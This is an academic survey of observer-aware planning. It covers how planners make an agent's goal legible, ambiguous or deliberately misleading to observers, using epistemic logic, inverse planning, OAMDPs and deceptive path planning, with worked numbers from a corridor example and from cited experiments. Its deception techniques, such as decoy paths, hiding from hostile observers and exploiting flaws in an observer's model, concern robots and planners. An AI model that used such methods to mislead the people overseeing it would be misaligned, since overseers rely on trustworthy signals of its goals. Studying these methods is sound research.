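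The planner represents the observer's belief as a set of possible states. After each observation, the new set contains every state that can be reached from a state in the old set by one action that produces that observation. Every plan must achieve the true goal. A candidate goal counts as possible if it holds in at least one state of the final set. A *k-ambiguous* plan leaves at least k candidate goals possible, and a *j-legible* plan leaves at most j.

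The search must track both the actual state and the observer's belief, because two routes to the same physical state can leave the observer with different beliefs. A search that never revisits a physical state may therefore miss a route that achieves the goal. But distinguishing all possible beliefs from the start would take a lot of computation. Kulkarni and colleagues label each search node with the actual state and a limited number of other states from the observer's set. The label starts with only the actual state. Whenever the search fails, the planner allows one more state in the label and searches again, until it has covered all combinations.

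Only two parts of the algorithm depend on the aim. One is the goal test, which counts the candidate goals in the observer's set. The other is the heuristic, an estimate of the remaining distance that decides which node to examine next. For a legible plan, the heuristic is

h = h(true goal, from the actual state) + h(j − 1 permitted goals, from the belief) − h(n − j unwanted goals, from the belief)

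where n is the number of candidates. The minus sign steers the search away from beliefs in which the unwanted goals are nearly achieved. For an ambiguous plan, the corresponding term has a plus sign, which steers the search towards beliefs that contain the other k − 1 goals.

Kulkarni and colleagues also make ambiguous plans secure against an adversary who reruns the planner. Their planner picks a random set of k goals that includes the true one, then picks one of the k at random as a target. It finds a plan for the target, then looks for a plan that would produce the same observations but reach the true goal. They prove that even an adversary with unlimited computing power can identify the true goal with a probability of at most 1/k. The proof assumes that the k goals are equally likely, so an adversary with prior information could do better.

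This protection is an exception to the claim that only the goal formula has to change. The actions stay the same, but the planner also needs a randomised procedure around the search. The goal formula describes what the observer believes after one plan, so it cannot require that the planner would have produced the same observations for a different goal.

Deciding whether a plan exists is equally hard for both aims in the worst case. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. With m true-or-false variables there are 2^m states, so there are 2^(2^m) sets of states that the observer might hold, and a plan that visits no set twice can be that long. For the lower bound, they start from planning without observations, where a plan must reach its goal from every possible starting state,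 and they use that goal and its negation as the two candidates. A plan that leaves only the goal in the observer's set therefore works from every starting state.

The experiments used three standard planning domains: Blocksworld (stacking blocks), Logistics (transporting packages by truck and aeroplane) and Driverlog (deliveries that also require moving the drivers). Each domain had 50 random problems, each with five candidate goals. The observer saw only the type of each action, such as "unstack", not the objects involved. Ambiguous plans had to keep three goals possible, while legible plans could leave at most two. The table gives average times in seconds and average plan lengths in actions, with the shortest plan to the true goal for comparison.

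| Domain | Ambiguous plan | Legible plan | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 196.9 s, 12.33 actions | 213.68 s, 12.4 actions | 0.99 s, 9.6 actions |
| Logistics | 206.13 s, 28.63 actions | 247.9 s, 27.25 actions | 8.31 s, 23.74 actions |
| Driverlog | 145.03 s, 14.33 actions | 186.05 s, 13.5 actions | 1.54 s, 11.16 actions |

Plans that took account of the observer were 15 to 29 per cent longer than the shortest ones, but finding them took between 25 and 216 times as long. Legible plans took somewhat longer to find than ambiguous ones in every domain. Kulkarni and colleagues explain that this is because the planner must ensure that goals are absent from the observer's set. The requirement was fairly mild in their legibility runs, where the planner had to exclude only one of three goals. The averages leave out 25 of the 150 problems, on which the planner exceeded its 20-minute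 limit. The protection against reruns accounts for part of the time taken to find ambiguous plans. Without it, finding a suitable sequence of observations in Blocksworld took 122.7 seconds.

The same algorithm works when the observer already knows the goal and the actor wants to hide or reveal which plan it is following. The goal test then compares the plans that fit the observations. An actor hiding its plan needs observations that fit several very different plans, while an actor revealing its plan needs observations that fit only similar ones.

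This observer does not consider whether an actor with a given candidate goal would have behaved this way. If the observer saw the actor enter a corridor and later learned only that the trip had ended, all three corridor plans would be 2-ambiguous and none would be 1-legible. The planner would return the middle corridor when asked to conceal the goal, but would find no plan that discloses it.

### Where a false belief has to come from

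The observer in Kulkarni and colleagues' planner can lack knowledge but cannot hold a false belief. The observer's initial set of possible states includes the actual state, and every update keeps the actual state in the set, because the action that occurred is among those that could have caused the observation. The plan achieves the true goal, so that goal always remains possible at the end, and no goal test could make this planner produce a misleading plan.

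The argument for reusing the same actions is therefore weakest when the aim is to mislead. Knowledge has to be true, so the goal formula must use belief, but writing B*o* gB does not guarantee that a plan exists. As van Ditmarsch notes, updating an S5 model with an S5 event model always yields another S5 model. So a planner that starts from an S5 model and has only S5 events can give the observer only true beliefs, even if its language has an operator for belief.

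The actor can mislead only if the observer mistakes at least one event for another. The corridor model already includes such events, so only the goal formula has to change. If each move had only one event, whose precondition required a goal that fits the move, the planner would still find the legible and concealing plans but no misleading one. The same actions can serve all three aims only if the designer models what the actor can do separately from what the observer takes it to be doing.

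Planning languages do not always make this separation easy. Fabiano (2021), in *Comprehensive Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning*, judged that the existing epistemic action languages could not deal comprehensively with trust, dishonesty and deception. Some planners offer a few fixed types of action, such as changing the world, sensing and announcing, each with a built-in effect on beliefs, so a modeller cannot add a new kind of mistake. Others let the modeller list each action's effects on everyone's beliefs. This allows any result, but Fabiano warns that modellers can easily omit or misstate the more intricate effects. For the move east, for instance, a modeller might record that the observer believes gB and forget that the observer also believes that the actor believes gB. Fabiano proposes letting users define their own event models, from which the planner would calculate such effects.

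### Moves as announcements

Logicians who study lying have worked with truth-neutral updates for a long time. Suppose somebody announces φ and the listeners believe it. One way to model this is to delete all worlds where φ is false. That works for true announcements, but it would delete the actual world if φ were a lie. The alternative keeps every world and deletes only the listeners' arrows to worlds where φ is false:

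R′*b* = R*b* ∩ (W × ⟦φ⟧)

Here ⟦φ⟧ is the set of worlds where φ is true. *True Lies* (2016) uses this update for both honest and dishonest announcements. If [φ]ψ means that ψ holds after the update, then "ψ holds after a truthful announcement" becomes φ → [φ]ψ, and "ψ holds after a lie" becomes ¬φ → [φ]ψ. The two differ only in whether φ was true beforehand. However, a believed lie removes the deceived agent's loop at the actual world, as *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency* (2026) points out.

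These formulas describe a speaker outside the model, but the actor is inside it and has beliefs of its own. Van Ditmarsch shows that modelling Anne's lie that p as an outsider's false announcement that Anne believes p would also delete Anne's own arrows. Her beliefs would then become inconsistent, because she knows that p is false. Van Ditmarsch therefore changes only the listeners' arrows. In the corridor model, the actor's loop on the actual event has the same function.

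Going east affects the observer's belief about the goal just as the false statement "my goal is B" would, and going west affects it just as the true statement "my goal is A" would. Taking the middle corridor corresponds to silence. However, a statement gets its meaning from convention, and a lie takes no more effort to utter than the truth. A move gets its meaning from the observer's expectations about efficiency, and an actor heading for A needs two more units of effort to go east than to go west.

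Van Ditmarsch's omission of the speaker's intention suits a planner well, because the goal formula supplies the intention separately.

Van Ditmarsch argues that an agent can also lie by failing to act where the rules require action, provided everyone knows the rules, contrary to philosophers who hold that an omission is not a lie. Suppose the observer expects every A-bound actor to identify itself by going west. The presumed event for the middle corridor would then require gB, and an A-bound actor could mislead the observer for 3 units instead of 6. Strong concealment would become impossible because each corridor would indicate a single goal. This convention changes the event models but not the formulas.

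### Belief at the end or along the way

The goal formula of an epistemic planning task applies only to the final model. Kulkarni and colleagues' definitions have the same restriction, since they assume that the observer receives all observations after the plan has ended. An example in the preprint of their paper (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) does not fit this assumption. In it, a robot can assemble chairs or tables while an observer learns the type of each component it picks up. Chairs and tables both have legs, so a robot building a chair should start with the seat or the back to make its objective clearer. But an observer who receives the complete list at the end can rule out a table whether the robot picked up the seat or the legs first, so the definition of a j-legible plan does not favour starting with the seat.

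To express a preference for early disclosure, a designer can require a formula ψ to hold after every step from some step m onwards:

s₀ ⊗ α₁ ⊗ … ⊗ α*i* ⊨ ψ for every i from m to n

The planner can enforce this without changing the actions by discarding any model that fails ψ at step m or later. Concealment can apply from the beginning because the observer starts out unsure, but legibility can apply only after the observer has made at least one observation, since it cannot believe gA before then.

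The lowest-cost plan can depend on when the belief formulas apply. Suppose a camera at destination A shows the observer the actor's arrival. The observer then believes gA at the end even if the actor took the middle corridor, so the lowest-cost legible plan has cost 3 instead of 4, and no plan conceals the goal at the end. If the formulas apply when the actor enters a corridor, the actor still takes the west corridor to disclose its goal and the middle corridor to conceal it, as it would without the camera.

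An actor may also want the observer's belief to change during the plan, as when somebody plans a surprise. A plan that first conceals the truth and later reveals it doesn't require the observer to revise its beliefs, because new information only has to rule out possibilities. Misleading the observer first is harder, because the observer must then be able to give up a false belief, as the earlier case of the deceived observer with a camera showed.

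Candidate goals can move while the actor is travelling. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* includes simulations with a fixed true goal and a false goal that moves in a straight line. To stay ambiguous, the actor has to keep near the line of points equally far from both goals, which shifts as the false goal moves. An actor that exaggerates steers towards the moving false goal first and turns to the true one later. When a goal moves, the actor has to keep adjusting its path to maintain the same belief in the observer.

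### Friendly and hostile observers

An actor may want one observer to recognise its goal and another not to. Let *c* be a cooperative observer and *h* a hostile one. The goal formula is atA ∧ B*c* gA ∧ ¬B*h* gA, or a version with the strong form of concealment for *h*. If both observers start with the same beliefs, see the same things and interpret them the same way, no plan can satisfy this formula, because every move leaves them with the same beliefs about the goal.

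The formula becomes achievable if the observers see different things. Suppose, extending the constructed example, that the hostile observer *h* stands where it cannot tell the west corridor from the middle one. When the actor goes west, *c* believes gA, but *h* remains unsure because the actor might have taken the middle corridor, which fits both goals. Going west now reveals the goal to *c* and conceals it from *h* for 4 units.

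Sometimes the actor also wants to hide the fact that somebody else knows. Li and Wang (2021), in *Knowing How to Plan*, express such a task with an operator Kh*i* φ, which means that agent *i* knows how to bring about φ. More precisely, there is a plan that *i* can carry out, and *i* knows that this plan will make φ true. The plan may contain branches, but only on conditions that *i* can check from its own knowledge. One of their formulas is

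Kh₁(K₂φ ∧ ¬K₃K₂φ)

Agent 1 knows how to ensure that agent 2 knows φ while agent 3 does not know that agent 2 knows it. Agent 3 may know φ itself. In the corridor example, *h* might already know that the goal is A. If the actor then goes west, *c* recognises the goal, but *h* cannot tell whether *c* has, because the actor might have taken the middle corridor.

In a formula about knowledge, keeping φ from agent 3 is enough to hide agent 2's knowledge of it, because if agent 3 knew that agent 2 knows φ, then φ would be true and agent 3 would know it too. This doesn't hold for belief, since a hostile observer may believe that the cooperative one believes gA, consider that belief mistaken, and believe gB instead. With belief operators, a designer therefore has to write both conditions into the formula, that agent 3 does not believe φ and that agent 3 does not believe that agent 2 believes φ.

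Li and Wang's operator can also express the purpose of concealment. Their formula Kh₁(φ ∧ ¬Kh₂¬φ) means that agent 1 knows how to achieve φ in such a way that agent 2 will not know how to undo it. For a convoy that wants to evade an assassin, a formula of this type may be a better goal than keeping the enemy ignorant of the destination. An enemy who can cover every possible destination is dangerous even without knowing the right one, and knowing it does not help an enemy who has nobody nearby.

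Li and Wang give an algorithm that checks such formulas in time polynomial in the size of its input, which includes a complete list of states and transitions. That list may be exponentially longer than the compact description Kulkarni and colleagues start from, so the result is consistent with their EXPSPACE result. Li and Wang's models use S5 relations, so they cover disclosure and concealment but not false belief.

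Kulkarni and colleagues proposed mixed groups of friendly and hostile observers as future work. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for robot motion with a planner called DUBIOUS. Each observer sees only part of the area and has a motive between −1 (hostile) and +1 (friendly). The planner uses the probabilities that observers assign to the goals instead of a formula. A path's legibility to an observer is the probability that observer assigns to the true goal, averaged over the part of the path they can see, with more weight on earlier moments. The objective sums legibility for the friendly observers and one minus legibility for the hostile ones, each weighted by the strength of the observer's motive.

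A single parameter determines whether the robot heads for a decoy goal while hostile observers are watching or stays out of their sight. Yammanuru and colleagues call the second strategy "ambiguous", although the robot avoids observers and does not balance the probabilities of the goals.

The table gives legibility scores from their simulations with one friendly and one hostile observer.

| What the observers see | Path | Friendly observer | Hostile observer |
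|---|---|---|---|
| Views overlap partly (motives +1 and −1) | Straight line | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| | Decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| | Avoidance | 0.540 | 0 |
| Friendly view lies inside hostile view (+1 and −0.25) | Straight line | 0.431 | 0.442 |
| | Decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 |
| Hostile view lies inside friendly view (+0.25 and −1) | Straight line | 0.442 | 0.431 |
| | Decoy | 0.369 | 0.368 |

When the observers' views overlapped only partly, the robot could inform one observer and mislead or avoid the other. But the score of 0 for avoidance overstates the success, because Yammanuru and colleagues set the probability of the true goal to 0 for an observer who sees nothing. A Bayesian observer would instead keep its initial probability for each goal.

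When one observer's view lay inside the other's, their scores stayed almost equal and fell together. With the strongly friendly observer, the straight line scored better on the problem's own objective, at 0.431 + 0.25 × (1 − 0.442) ≈ 0.57, than the decoy path, at 0.390 + 0.25 × (1 − 0.400) = 0.54. The planner can miss such a solution because the function it actually optimises rewards belief in the decoy, not disbelief in the true goal. This is the numerical counterpart of the difference between B*o* gB and ¬B*o* gA.

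The decoy strategy worked best against a single hostile observer when the candidate goals lay in opposite directions. The legibility score fell from 0.676 on the straight line to 0.234. For several steps in the middle of the 40-point path, the simulated observer was almost 100 per cent confident that the decoy was the goal. It switched to the true goal only shortly before step 30.

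## Goal inference as probabilistic inverse planning

In the event models, a turn west makes the observer believe outright that the goal is A. In inverse planning, the turn instead raises the probability that the observer gives to A, by an amount that depends on the costs. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum developed the method in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) as a model of how people infer goals from movement. Researchers on observer-aware planning have since used it in planners to model the observer.

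### From costs to probabilities

The calculation has three steps.

1. Solve the planning problem once for each candidate goal g. This gives a value Q*(s, a | g) for every action a in every state s, which is minus the lowest expected cost of reaching g if the actor begins with a.
2. Turn these values into a probability for each action with a softmax: π(a | s, g) = exp(β Q*(s, a | g)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′ | g)), where the sum runs over all available actions a′.
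3. Apply Bayes' rule: P(g | s, a) = π(a | s, g) P(g) / Σ π(a | s, g′) P(g′), where the sum runs over all candidate goals g′.

The rationality parameter β represents how efficient the observer expects the actor to be. At β = 0 the observer expects random choices, and as β grows the observer becomes more confident that the actor will choose the most efficient action. When the actor takes several actions, the result of step 3 for one action becomes the prior for the next.

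In the corridor example, the actor chooses only once, so Q* is minus the total cost of the trip. With β = 1, an actor going to A gives the three corridors the weights exp(−4) = 0.0183, exp(−3) = 0.0498 and exp(−6) = 0.0025. Dividing each weight by their sum, 0.0706, gives the first column of probabilities below. The observer starts with equal priors.

| Corridor | Probability if the goal is A | Probability if the goal is B | Belief in A afterwards |
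|---|---|---|---|
| West | 0.259 | 0.035 | 0.88 |
| Middle | 0.705 | 0.705 | 0.50 |
| East | 0.035 | 0.259 | 0.12 |

An actor heading for A turns west only about a quarter of the time, but the turn is still strong evidence for A because an actor heading for B turns west even less often. The odds of A against B after the turn are exp(2β), or 7.4 to 1 here, because the trip through the west corridor takes two units more for B than for A.

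These numbers depend heavily on β. At β = 0.25, the belief in A after a turn west is only 0.62. At β = 3 it is 0.998, although that observer gave an A-bound actor less than a 5 per cent chance of going west. The softmax never assigns a probability of zero, so this observer is never left without an explanation, unlike the strict observer in the event model. But an observer who expects near-perfect efficiency draws a very confident conclusion from behaviour that fits neither goal well.

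### What people infer from a path

Baker and colleagues compared the method's inferences with human judgements. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched animations of "aliens" moving through a 17-by-9 grid towards one of three marked goals. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

One comparison shows why the observer's model must also evaluate the paths not taken. A wall stood between the starting point and the goals. When the wall was solid, the way around it was about equally good for goals A and B, and participants judged the two about equally likely. When the wall had a gap and the alien took the same path around it, participants doubted B early on, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap.

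Baker and colleagues compared three models of an agent's goals and a heuristic. In the simplest model, the agent keeps one goal throughout, so the observer can explain a detour only as noise. In the second, the goal can change after any step, and in the third, the agent can have a subgoal on the way. Under the heuristic, the observer considers only the latest movement and infers the goal it points to. The changing-goal model fitted the ratings in this experiment best, with β = 2 and a goal-change parameter of 0.25. An observer who assumes that goals can change gives old evidence less weight than recent evidence, so an actor who wants to mislead that observer has to keep supplying misleading evidence.

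The participants were told that each alien was moving towards a goal and had no reason to think that it was performing for them. The results therefore support the method for observers who make the keyhole assumption.

### Two plan costs instead of a full policy

Solving a planning problem for every state and goal is expensive in large domains. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, need only two plan costs per goal. For a sequence of observed actions O, let c(g, O) be the cost of the cheapest plan for g that contains O in the right order, and c(g, ¬O) the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't. Their likelihood depends on the difference:

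Δ(g, O) = c(g, O) − c(g, ¬O)

P(O | g) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ(g, O)))

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior as before. The observations are more likely under a goal if avoiding them would have increased the cost of the actor's plan for reaching it. Suppose an agent on a grid first moves up, and there are three possible goals: one directly above it, one above and to the left, and one above and to the right. The move is optimal for all three, but the goal directly above becomes the most likely because it is the only one that would have required a longer path without that move.

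Ramírez and Geffner add a marker fact for each observed action so that an unmodified planner can take the observations into account. An observed action sets its marker only if the previous marker is already set. Requiring the last marker to be true at the end yields plans that contain the whole observed sequence, and requiring it to be false yields plans that do not.

For the turn west in the corridor example, Δ is 4 − 3 = 1 for goal A and 6 − 3 = 3 for goal B. With β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.269 and 0.047, and the belief in A is 0.85 instead of 0.88. The values differ because the formula compares west only with the best alternative and leaves out the third corridor. Ramírez and Geffner describe this as an approximation. If a goal has four optimal plans and only one contains the observations, their formula gives the observations a likelihood of one half, whereas counting all four plans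 would give one quarter.

Tests of the method covered six domains with 15 problems each. With an optimal planner and half of the actions visible, the hidden goal was among the most likely ones in every problem. In a blocks domain with 20 candidate words, this took an average of 1,423 seconds per problem. A faster planner that kept improving its plans for up to 240 seconds did equally well in that domain. A greedy planner that stopped at its first plan took 53 seconds but ranked the hidden goal among the most likely in only 54 per cent of the problems. Poor estimates of plan cost therefore lead to poor inferences, which matters for an actor that uses the same shortcut to predict what its observer will infer.

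### A reward on the observer's belief

So far the actor has had no say in the matter. Miura and Zilberstein (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, build the observer into the actor's planning problem. They start from a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, an initial state, a discount factor and a reward for each action in each state. An observer-aware MDP (OAMDP) keeps everything except the reward and adds three elements:

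- a set Θ of *types*, such as the actor's possible goals or capabilities;
- a belief function, which gives the probabilities that the actor assumes the observer to assign to the types after each history of states and actions;
- a reward R(s, a, b), which depends on the state, the action and the observer's belief b.

The actor looks for the policy that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. The belief function can be any rule, but Miura and Zilberstein mostly use the softmax and Bayes' rule of Baker and colleagues. The OAMDP is a special case of the interactive POMDP, a multi-agent model. In an OAMDP, the observer is passive and the actor knows how the observer draws conclusions.

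The reward determines whether the actor reveals its goal, misleads the observer about it, or conceals it. For legibility, Miura and Zilberstein use the negative Euclidean distance between the observer's belief and a belief that is certain of the true goal. For misleading, the reward increases with the probability the observer assigns to a false goal. For concealment, it is the entropy of the observer's belief, but it also has to include the actor's ordinary task because the actor could otherwise keep its goal obscure by doing nothing.

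A simpler reward shows the trade-off in the corridor example. It is a score for the belief at the entrance, multiplied by a weight *w*, minus the travel cost.

| Aim | Score | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legible | probability of A | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Misleading | probability of B | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Concealing | entropy in bits | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

For the legible aim, the reward is −4 + 0.88*w* for west and −3 + 0.50*w* for the middle corridor. West is better once *w* exceeds 1/0.381, or 2.63. Below that, the planner takes the middle corridor and leaves the observer uncertain about the goal. For the misleading aim, east has a fixed penalty three units larger than the middle corridor's for the same gain in belief, so *w* has to exceed 7.88. Concealment needs no minimum weight because the middle corridor has both the smallest penalty and the highest entropy.

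The critical weights are higher when the observer expects less efficient behaviour. At β = 0.25, they are 8.2 for disclosure and 24.5 for misleading. As β grows, they fall towards lower limits of 2 and 6, because the observer's belief can rise by at most one half.

As with the goal formulas, only the reward differs between these three aims, while the actions, transitions and belief function stay the same. But a choice that is explicit in the formulas can be hidden in a reward. With the middle corridor closed, the weak and strong concealing formulas gave different results. That difference is lost with an entropy reward, because entropy measures only how unsure the observer is, not whether the observer favours the truth or a falsehood. West and east produce the same entropy, so the planner takes the shorter route, west, and leaves the observer 88 per cent sure of the truth.

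With two goals, the distance that Miura and Zilberstein use for legibility ranks beliefs just as the probability of the true goal does. With three goals, it also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. For example, a belief of 0.5 in the true goal scores better if the other half is spread over both false goals than if it is all on one of them. An actor may therefore spend effort on spreading the observer's remaining belief across the false goals.

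### Looking as if one has no goal

For explicability, Miura and Zilberstein add a type that acts at random and penalise the actor for the probability the observer assigns to that type. Adding this type can also change the results for legibility. In the corridor example, if the random type chooses each corridor with probability one third and the observer starts with equal probabilities for A, B and the random type, the observer assigns 0.53 to the random type and 0.41 to A after a turn west. After a turn into the middle corridor, the observer assigns 0.19 to the random type and 0.40 to A.

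The detour west still makes A far more likely than B, but it barely increases the probability of A. The weight needed to justify the detour rises from 2.63 to about 114. Legible behaviour therefore depends on the observer assuming that the actor has one of the listed goals. If the observer isn't sure of that, odd behaviour mostly suggests that the actor has none of them.

Miura and Zilberstein observe the same conflict in a maze, where a legible agent detours away from both goals and so looks more like a random agent. When they combine the rewards for legibility and explicability, the detour is smaller.

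### The belief as a notepad

An ordinary MDP is easy to solve because the best action depends only on the current state. In an OAMDP, two histories can lead to the same physical state but leave the observer with different beliefs, so the agent's future rewards can differ. If the observer is Bayesian, the planner can make the best action depend only on the current state again by treating each pair of physical state and observer belief as one state, but there may be a great many such pairs.

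Miura and Zilberstein ask how hard it is to decide whether some policy reaches a given expected reward within a given number of steps. With a Bayesian observer, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. This assumes that the number of steps is polynomial in the size of the problem and that computing the reward takes at most polynomial memory.

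The hardness proof stores the truth values of variables in the observer's belief. It starts from a logical formula whose variables are set one after another, some by the actor and some by chance. Each variable has its own type. Setting a variable to false is impossible for its type, so the observer's probability for that type drops to zero and stays there. After the last move, the types that remain determine the truth values, and the reward is 1 if the formula is true. The actor can guarantee this reward if and only if it can make the formula true whatever chance does, and deciding this is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

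Even in deterministic environments, finding the best stationary policy, one whose actions depend only on the physical state, is NP-hard. These results do not show that inverse planning is easier than Kulkarni and colleagues' search problem, which is EXPSPACE-complete. Their observer sees only part of what happens, and their plans may be exponentially long.

Miura and Zilberstein tested an exact search algorithm, AO*, and a sampling algorithm, UCT, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. AO* failed to solve some problems within 60 minutes and 2 gigabytes of memory. UCT improved on the ordinary shortest-path policy in every problem but one, where that policy was already optimal. But UCT gives no guarantee after a fixed number of simulations. In *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs*, Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein (2024) developed two algorithms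 with guarantees. Both round the observer's belief to points on a regular grid, and the better one, Grid-RTDP, performed comparably to the earlier approach.

### Speaking with blocks

In Miura and Zilberstein's maze, an agent going to A steps south with a probability of about 0.08, and an agent going to B does so with a probability of about 0.05. If the observer sees the agent choose south, the observer's belief that the goal is A rises from 0.5 to about 0.62. South is a poor choice for both goals but a worse one for B, so an agent that wants observers to recognise A as its goal starts by going south.

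The blocks example works the same way. The agent has to spell "ARMS", but the observer considers "RAMS" possible too. The most efficient plan for either word begins by taking the S off its stack, so that move doesn't help the observer distinguish between them. The legible agent first puts the R on the A, after which "RAMS" takes more effort to complete than "ARMS". In a variant, the observer wonders whether the agent can handle an awkwardly shaped R, and the agent picks it up and puts it down again to show that it can.

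In *Action Selection for Transparent Planning*, MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2018) had already built a planner for legible behaviour in domains of this kind. Its observer uses Ramírez and Geffner's formula, and its reward is the negative of the distance to certainty about the true goal. For the planner to succeed, the probability of the true goal must exceed that of every other candidate by at least 1/n, where n is the number of candidates. With two candidates, the observer must be at least 75 per cent sure of the true goal. In the corridor example, west satisfies this condition at β = 1 but not at β = 0.25.

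MacNally and colleagues compared their transparent planner with LAMA, a standard planner that only pursues the goal, and counted the actions until the observer was convinced. The transparent planner needed between 15 and 56 per cent fewer actions on average across nine domains when the observer used the cost-difference formula. They then switched, without telling the planner, to an observer that judged goals by their landmarks, which are steps that every plan for a goal has to include. Here the planner did at best 4 per cent better than LAMA, and in one domain it needed 92 per cent more actions. MacNally and colleagues conclude that it "overfits" observers who reason about cost. The experiments show how much a wrong observer model can hurt performance, but they had no human observers, so they don't show which model is right for people.

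They also remark that hiding a goal seems to require only a different target belief, which agrees with the OAMDP. However, they found it hard to think of a setting where it would be worth hiding a goal from a purely passive observer.

### How close to the goal deception can last

For movement on a map, Masters and Sardina simplify Ramírez and Geffner's formula. For each goal, they take the lowest cost of reaching it from the actor's current location and subtract the lowest cost of reaching it from the start. The lower the result, the more probable the goal. The probabilities depend only on where the actor is, not on how it got there, so a planner can calculate them for the whole map in advance.

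Near the true goal, every location makes that goal the most probable. Masters and Sardina derive how far this zone must extend. Let *a* be the cost from the start to the true goal, *b* the cost from the start to a false goal, and *c* the cost between the two goals. On the cheapest route between the goals, at a distance *r* from the true one, the two goals are equally probable if their cost differences are equal:

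r − a = (c − r) − b, so r = (c + a − b) / 2

No path can remain deceptive closer to the true goal than the smallest *r* over all false goals. If both goals lie 10 units from the start and 8 units from each other, *r* is 4, and the actor can complete at most 60 per cent of its journey before its last deceptive point. A false goal further from the start lets the actor stay deceptive for longer. If it lies 14 units from the start and the other distances stay the same, *r* is 2. If the true goal lies directly on the way to the false one, *r* is 0, and the actor can remain ambiguous until it arrives.

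Masters and Sardina tested four ways of using this limit on 50 problems from video-game maps. In the first strategy, the path goes to the false goal and then to the true one. In the other three, it goes to the point at distance *r* and then to the true goal. One of these uses an optimal route, one favors locations closer to the false goal, and one excludes every truthful location before that point. The table shows how many paths were deceptive halfway to the limit and just before it.

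| Strategy | Average path cost | Deceptive at 50% | Deceptive at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| False goal first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Cheapest route through the limit point | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| The same, closer to the false goal | 245.6 | 72% | 70% |
| The same, without truthful locations | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

The last strategy deceived the observer throughout with a path only 15 per cent longer than the shortest one, whereas visiting the false goal first made the path 74 per cent longer. Finding the path took about 700 times as long as with the simpler strategies, mainly because the program calculated the probabilities during the search instead of beforehand.

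The observer in these tests was the same formula that the planner used. Masters and Sardina point out that a person would recognize the first strategy as deceptive as soon as the actor passed the false goal without stopping. The formula fails to identify the real goal until the actor reaches the limit, because it considers only the actor's current location.

*Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) extends deceptive planning to environments where actions have uncertain outcomes. The observer expects an actor with a given goal to follow a policy that balances low cost against randomness. A parameter α sets the balance and acts roughly as the inverse of β. The actor minimises one of two costs. For exaggeration, the cost of a state is 1 plus the probability of the true goal minus that of the most probable false goal. For ambiguity, it is the sum of the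 differences between the probabilities of all pairs of goals. If we apply the exaggeration cost only to the corridor entrances, it is 1.76 for west, 1 for the middle and 0.24 for east.

Both versions use the same linear programme, whose constraints ensure that the actor reaches its true goal with the highest possible probability. A second programme then selects the quickest of the equally deceptive policies. Savas and colleagues also show that deception is pointless when the observer expects no efficiency at all, because such an observer considers every goal equally likely whatever the actor does. The planner then sends the actor to its goal by the shortest route.

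Masters and Sardina consider a naive observer reasonable for a first encounter but expect one who meets the actor repeatedly to adapt. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) studies an observer who can learn from one encounter to the next. It builds on a deceptive MDP, which resembles an OAMDP but has a set of candidate reward functions instead of goals. The actor again maximises a reward that depends on the observer's belief about which candidate is the true one.

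### When the observer sees only part of the route

In an OAMDP the observer sees every state. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* removes this assumption with the PO-OAMDP model, in which the observer receives an observation after each action that may be incomplete or missing. The observer keeps a probability for every possible state of the world, including the actor's location and goal. It updates these probabilities using the probability of each transition, the action's probability under the softmax policy, and the probability of the observation given the result. The actor knows what the observer has seen, so it can track the observer's belief exactly.

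The second change replaces the fixed type that the observer tries to infer with a *target variable* that can take a new value at each step. The target may still be the actor's goal, which can now change along the way, or it may be the actor's next action, which lets the model express predictability. Any OAMDP that uses the softmax observer can be rewritten as a PO-OAMDP, and with a Bayesian observer the new problem is still PSPACE-complete.

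The experiments used mazes with hidden and visible cells. In one, the agent had to cross a single visible row on its way to one of three goals. To disclose the left goal, it crossed at the far left rather than at the nearest cell, which would have suggested the middle goal. It then went back into view several times before continuing. Its disappearance also informed the observer, since an agent bound for another goal would more probably have appeared in the next visible cell. Its overall score was −3.59, compared with −4.12 for the shortest route, and its travel penalty was only slightly higher (0.15 compared with 0.13).

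In another maze, the left goal had a short route and a longer one with more visible cells. The agent took the short route when the observer always noticed it in a visible cell, and the longer route when the observer noticed it there only half the time.

Rewarding an agent only for what the observer believes can leave it with no reason to finish. Once the observer was nearly certain that the agent was heading for the left goal, further steps carried almost no penalty, and the algorithm had trouble finding a policy that reached the goal. In a test of predictability, the agent did best by staying out of sight and choosing "down" forever, because the observer was mistaken about the agent's location and kept correctly predicting "down". Adding a small penalty for every move solved both problems.

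### Repeating a telling move

The agent that kept returning to the visible row was exploiting a weakness in its observer. MacNally and colleagues' robot behaves similarly. It has to spell "BASH" while the observer also considers "HABS" a possible goal, and it starts by building "ASH". If the observer is still not convinced, the robot can take the A off and put it back.

The corridor example shows why this works. Suppose the actor could slip back to the start unseen and enter the west corridor a second time. An observer who treats each entry as a fresh choice would multiply the odds by 7.4 again, raising the belief in A from 0.88 to 0.98. A person would more likely wonder why the actor had come back. The observer models of Masters and Sardina and of Savas and colleagues can't be misled this way, because their probabilities depend only on the start and the current location.

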